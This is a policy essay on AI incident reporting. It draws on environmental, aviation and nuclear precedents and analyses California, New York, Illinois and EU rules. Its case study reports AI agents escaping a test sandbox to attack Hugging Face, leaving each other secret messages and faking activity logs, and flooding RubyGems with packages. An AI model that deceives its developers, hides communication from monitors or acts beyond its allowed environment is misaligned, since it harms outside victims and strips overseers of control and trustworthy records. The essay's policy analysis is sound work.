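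The promise would also reduce the incentive to avoid looking for incidents. In the example, a company that never checks its logs expects to lose $16 million, so with the promise it would save $4 million by not checking, instead of $24 million. A penalty of just over $10 million for poor monitoring, payable if an outsider found the incident first, would remove that $4 million advantage. But companies would have to believe the promise, which is hard if the office that reads the reports also buys the models.

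### Polluters who reported themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency has run a leniency scheme since 1995. A company can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds a violation through its own regular checks, reports it within 21 days and before an inspector or a lawsuit would have exposed it, and corrects it. The agency may still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the rule. Under similar terms, OpenAI would have received no leniency for the Hugging Face attack, because the victim announced it first. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach would have missed the deadline by eight days.

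Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied this scheme in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011). They found that facilities reporting their own violations went on to comply better and improved their environmental performance. Regulators also shifted their attention away from these facilities, which the later results suggest was justified. The study doesn't prove that reporting caused the improvement, because a manager who had already decided to clean up a factory might report old violations as part of the same effort.

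Other research on the scheme is less encouraging. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that companies mostly reported minor violations, such as failures to file paperwork. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. A leniency scheme for AI might therefore collect reports of many trivial incidents and few serious ones unless developers also expected inspections, and no US agency routinely inspects their logs.

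### Pilots and reactor operators

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines. The FAA responded by setting up a confidential scheme for reporting near misses and had NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run it.

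*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) calls the US Aviation Safety Reporting System the gold standard of voluntary reporting. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA generally can't use them to punish anyone, though accidents and crimes aren't protected. The FAA also involved the industry early in the design. NASA has received more than 2 million reports, and some revealed hazards that no other source had.

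Sending reports to a neutral body was not enough to make close-call reporting work on US railways. NASA also runs a scheme there, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join a voluntary scheme more readily, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, but AI staff have almost none. A pilot who reports a mistake fears losing a licence, which the FAA can promise not to take away. An engineer at an AI company has no such licence and is more likely to fear punishment by the employer, which no regulator can waive.

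The nuclear industry's scheme covers companies instead of individuals. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio handled a stuck valve, but the lesson never reached the staff of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A similar valve stuck there in March 1979, and the reactor core partly melted. By the end of that year, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates its members' plants and shares lessons from their failures. Chief executives hear one another's ratings in private, and poor ratings can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

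Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the institute had influence because one serious accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country, which gave each company a reason to care about the worst-run plant. The law also requires reactor owners to share the cost of compensation after a very large accident. Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed. The institute had long criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but little changed until 1987, when the federal regulator shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the owner's board to act, and the company's top leaders left.

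The institute's candour depends on its reports staying secret. It gave them to the regulator on condition that the regulator not release them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court upheld this arrangement against a campaign group that wanted to read them. The public therefore has to trust that the institute and the regulator are doing their jobs.

The nearest equivalent in AI is an agreement between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed it, but the Future of Life Institute found little information about how they use it. The Forum has no known inspectors, ratings or link to insurance. AI developers also don't share the cost of each other's accidents, and a scandal at one may send customers to another. An attack bad enough to turn the public against all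 AI companies might give them the common interest that reactor owners had.

### The rules in December 2026

Three American states and the European Union have laws that require AI developers to report incidents. Defence contracts also include an older requirement to report cyberattacks.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | Who may read it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
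| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at imminent risk | State officials, who may pass it to the legislature or the federal government | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | State officials | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
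| Illinois's SB 315 (reports from January 2028) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | State officials | $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code | EU officials, and foreign governments that sign confidentiality agreements | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
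| US defence contracts (long-standing) | Contractors that hold protected military information | Cyber incidents affecting that information or the systems that hold it | Defense Department | 72 hours | The department and those who help it respond | Loss of contracts, and lawsuits for false claims |

In the summer of 2026, only California's law and the European one required AI developers to report safety incidents. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, but its reporting duty begins in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

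The defence clause is older than today's AI models and is meant to protect military information from intruders. A contractor whose model breaks into someone else's website therefore doesn't have to report the break-in under the clause unless it affects military information. The clause also doesn't apply to contracts that are only for off-the-shelf commercial products, so it may not cover ordinary chatbot subscriptions.

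California and New York both weakened their laws before they took effect. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists late amendments to SB 53 that limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York also cut its penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

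A claim of regulatory capture needs specific evidence, such as legal duties that were narrowed after industry pressure. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that legislators softened SB 53 to overcome the industry's objections. But Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, so legislators may have had to choose between a weak law and none. Anthropic also supported SB 53, which created new duties for the company.

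The American penalties are small compared with the other costs of an incident. In the worked example with a government relationship, silence is $8 million cheaper than disclosure. A $1 million fine for hiding the incident, with a 40 per cent chance of exposure, adds only $0.4 million to the expected cost of silence. The fine would have to exceed $20 million to make disclosure cheaper. The European maximum is large enough, since 3 per cent of the $17 billion that Anthropic earned in a single quarter is $510 million. But no fine applies to an incident that falls outside the law's definition.

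### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the Hugging Face attack against that definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack hurt nobody, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. It could therefore qualify only under the fourth category, which covers models that deceive their developers and has several conditions.

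The model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena considered this arguable in July, because the public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence is stronger now. Outside researchers later reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Falsifying records that a developer relies on is deception in any ordinary sense.

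The deception must also happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED took this to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion as not covering that test, because OpenAI designed it to measure hacking skill, not to see whether its models would deceive it or attack a real company. Their reading fits the text better, because the quoted words would be unnecessary if any evaluation counted.

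The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena thought an attack with no injuries and limited costs fell far short of that. Someone could reasonably argue the opposite, since about 700 agents joined the attack and OpenAI's controls failed to contain them. But the developer makes this judgement first, and it can conclude without lying that it doesn't have to report.

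The law also may not cover the unreleased model behind most of the attack. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that model passed the threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's released model, also took part, so the threshold alone probably would not have excused the company.

California's emergency office agreed that OpenAI had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow, one of its deputy directors, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI and the outside researchers published their reports later that month. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. If an office receives no reports, it can't tell whether there were no qualifying incidents or companies decided that theirs didn't qualify.

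OpenAI did report the attack to the European AI Office, although European law is not much clearer. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators defined a "serious incident" with finished products in mind. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude most hacking. The European Commission's guidelines and the code of practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document binds a court.

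The law may also cover only models that are on sale in Europe. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, while the events that led to the attack were already under way. The model's involvement probably brought the rest of the case within the law, which might not have covered an attack by unreleased models alone. OpenAI didn't report an incident from May 2026, in which its agents filled RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of unwanted packages. It hasn't said whether it reported the Medicare breach to the Office.

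OpenAI's European report on the attack, like its report on the German wiki, suggests that legal duties can outweigh commercial ties. The evidence is weak, though, because OpenAI also admitted the attack publicly, so it lost little by telling the Office.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to serious incidents during training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI had opposed the law, so this is one of the few positions a company seems to have changed because of the incidents. When the news came out on 24 August, OpenAI had not yet told Services Australia about the Medicare breach.

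Newsom has ordered state agencies to recommend a new definition that covers such incidents. The Institute for Law & AI proposes making certain events reportable even if they cause no harm. These include a model getting around its developer's controls, a cyberattack by a model acting on its own, and the theft of an unreleased model. The duty would apply to any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes, including one still in training. A company can usually tell whether such an event happened without estimating the risk of catastrophe, so concerns about contracts are less likely to influence its answer.

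When the deadline starts also matters. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident. The Illinois deadline starts when a developer learns enough to support a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), so a company can't delay a report until its investigation is complete. If a broader law had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under a 72-hour rule, or by 27 August under a 15-day rule, instead of emailing on 10 September. Even then, the report would have gone to an American state. Neither SB 53 nor the European duty requires a company to tell the victim, so legislators would have to add that requirement.

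A major drawback of early reporting is that an agency could receive more reports than it can read. OpenAI alone had tens of thousands of incidents under review in the autumn. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies report most events periodically and in aggregate, and report rapidly only the few that need an urgent response.

The other drawback is that companies may test less. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from models they use internally. But it doesn't set a minimum standard for those assessments, so a company can reduce what the state learns by doing fewer of them. A broader duty to report test incidents would give companies more reason to test less. The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. That duty would need enforcement, for example by an auditor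 who checks what share of runs the company monitors, because otherwise an early reporting trigger could penalize the developers that look hardest for incidents.

Misuse needs different reporting triggers. The state definition covers misuse only if the consequences are extreme, so even eight killings like those in Tumbler Ridge would fall short of its catastrophic threshold. Rules could require developers to report every break-in by hackers using their models, whichever country the hackers worked for, which would make it harder to publicize only some of them. A duty to report every user who writes about violence would expose many innocent people to the police. Developers could instead report regular totals of bans and police referrals, which would intrude much less on users' privacy.

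### Who should read the reports?

A company has most reason to soften a report when the report goes to one of its customers. The federal warning system that Emil Michael is designing would have this problem if the Pentagon ran it, because the Pentagon buys from most of the companies that would report. An agency whose job is to promote American technology would have a different reason to prefer good news, as Japan's nuclear regulator did. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes avoid asking for incident reports because the reports could make the regulators look bad.

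The state recipients are more independent. New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, and the emergency offices in California and Illinois plan for disasters. But they may lack technical knowledge, and AI experts often move between governments and companies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists one contributor who has since joined California's emergency office, another who has joined Anthropic, and an adviser who now works for OpenAI. A small agency may struggle to find experts who have never worked for a developer and won't later join one, though these moves don't show that anyone did a company a favour.

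A body that collects reports but has no power to punish, such as NASA, can make a more believable promise of leniency. But it can't force a company to report, and another body still has to punish serious concealment. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems seldom achieve both learning and accountability, because fear of punishment discourages the reports that people could learn from. AI may need a confidential channel for near misses and a compulsory one for serious incidents. A company unwilling to accuse anyone publicly could also use the confidential channel to report ambiguous misuse, such as activity that may involve an allied government.

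Reporting an incident to several governments would make it harder for any one of them to suppress it. If three agencies each had a 30 per cent chance of following up an embarrassing report, and each decided independently, there would be a 66 per cent chance that at least one followed up. European law allows the Commission to share information with foreign governments under confidentiality agreements, so American officials could learn of incidents that developers don't have to report at home.

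The main drawback of reporting rules is duplicated work. Wei and Heim count at least 45 cyber reporting requirements, some of them overlapping, at 22 US federal agencies. A shared form would reduce the work, but each additional reader makes a leak more likely. A report about a government agency's abuse of a model could also reach that same agency and help it hide the evidence.

American law may be moving towards having fewer governments receive incident reports. SB 53 lets California's emergency office accept a federal law or guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standards are at least as strict, even if it doesn't require reports to California. The provision, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, does not exclude standards written by a federal agency that buys from the companies, so a developer could end up reporting to the Pentagon instead of the state. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate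 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws. The draft would put a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models, so it could strengthen oversight while leaving only the federal government to receive incident reports.

### When should the public find out?

Under SB 53, the public can't request incident reports. California's emergency office will instead publish anonymous totals once a year, starting with a report due on 1 January 2027. These totals may reveal little, because if no developer thinks its incidents qualify, the first report could list zero incidents for a year in which models broke into several organisations. Anonymity also offers little protection in such a small industry, since most readers could guess which company had attacked another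 in July 2026.

A fixed delay before publication would suit most incidents better. The agency could keep the full report confidential while the company and the victim repaired the damage, then publish a summary with the developer's name after, say, six months. Fixing the date in advance would stop officials and companies from waiting until after a contract, an election or a share sale. It would also let researchers measure how long each company took to tell each audience.

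Reporting rules would give companies that already avoid documenting harms for fear of lawsuits another reason to write less down. A law could limit the use of reports in lawsuits while leaving victims free to prove their case from other evidence. The European Commission already does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This protects a company less than immunity would.

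Misuse reports need more protection for the people in them. An accused user may be innocent, and early publication can warn a criminal group that the police are watching. Publishing totals on time and named cases only after an investigation would avoid most of this harm. The totals would also show how many cases a developer had left out of its threat reports.

### Investigators and insiders

Under a reporting duty, a company gives its own account of an incident, and someone else has to check it. SB 53 requires only that a developer briefly describe the incident and say when it happened, why the law covers it and whether the company was using the model internally. Arnold and Llerena point out that such a report would not include how hard the test environment was to escape, whether there had been earlier warnings or how long the company took to react. The Institute for Law & AI wants California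 to be able to demand records and testimony, examine the systems involved with outside experts and publish what it finds. Developers would have to keep the evidence for five years.

The review of the Hugging Face attack shows what those powers would add. Mission Local reports that the outside researchers could examine 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, which is longer than the week or so Nolan described. They also agreed not to investigate whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. A state investigator could have investigated both questions without OpenAI's permission. The National Transportation Safety Board works with the companies involved when it investigates US air crashes. It has no regulatory power, and Wei and Heim think this encourages the companies to cooperate.

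Investigators cost money, need access to closely guarded systems and may take engineers away from repairs. They are also political appointees or answer to people who are, so a governor who wanted a company's data centre could still discourage an inquiry. Illinois will add a private check by requiring outside audits. A developer there must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but auditors judge compliance with the act and may overlook incidents it doesn't define. They could also check whether politics influenced which misuse cases the developer left unpublished.

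Employees can reveal what neither the company nor an investigator has looked for. Staff told Reuters about the German wiki, presumably at some personal risk. SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers mainly cover those whose work involves managing safety risks. Late amendments removed contractors, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, and narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer in another department might therefore lack protection, and so might the staff of an outside testing company like Irregular, who knew about incidents at several developers.

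Extending whistleblower protection to contractors and all employees would be one of the cheaper reforms because it needs no new inspectors. It would also raise the chance that a hidden incident comes out, which makes hiding one riskier whatever the size of the fine. Some reports would be mistaken or malicious, and a careless one could reveal security secrets. Requiring staff to go to a designated office before the press would limit that damage, provided the office had no stake in the company's success. Misuse cases would need stricter limits, because an employee who thinks a company should have called the police may have a record of a private conversation with someone who has done nothing wrong.
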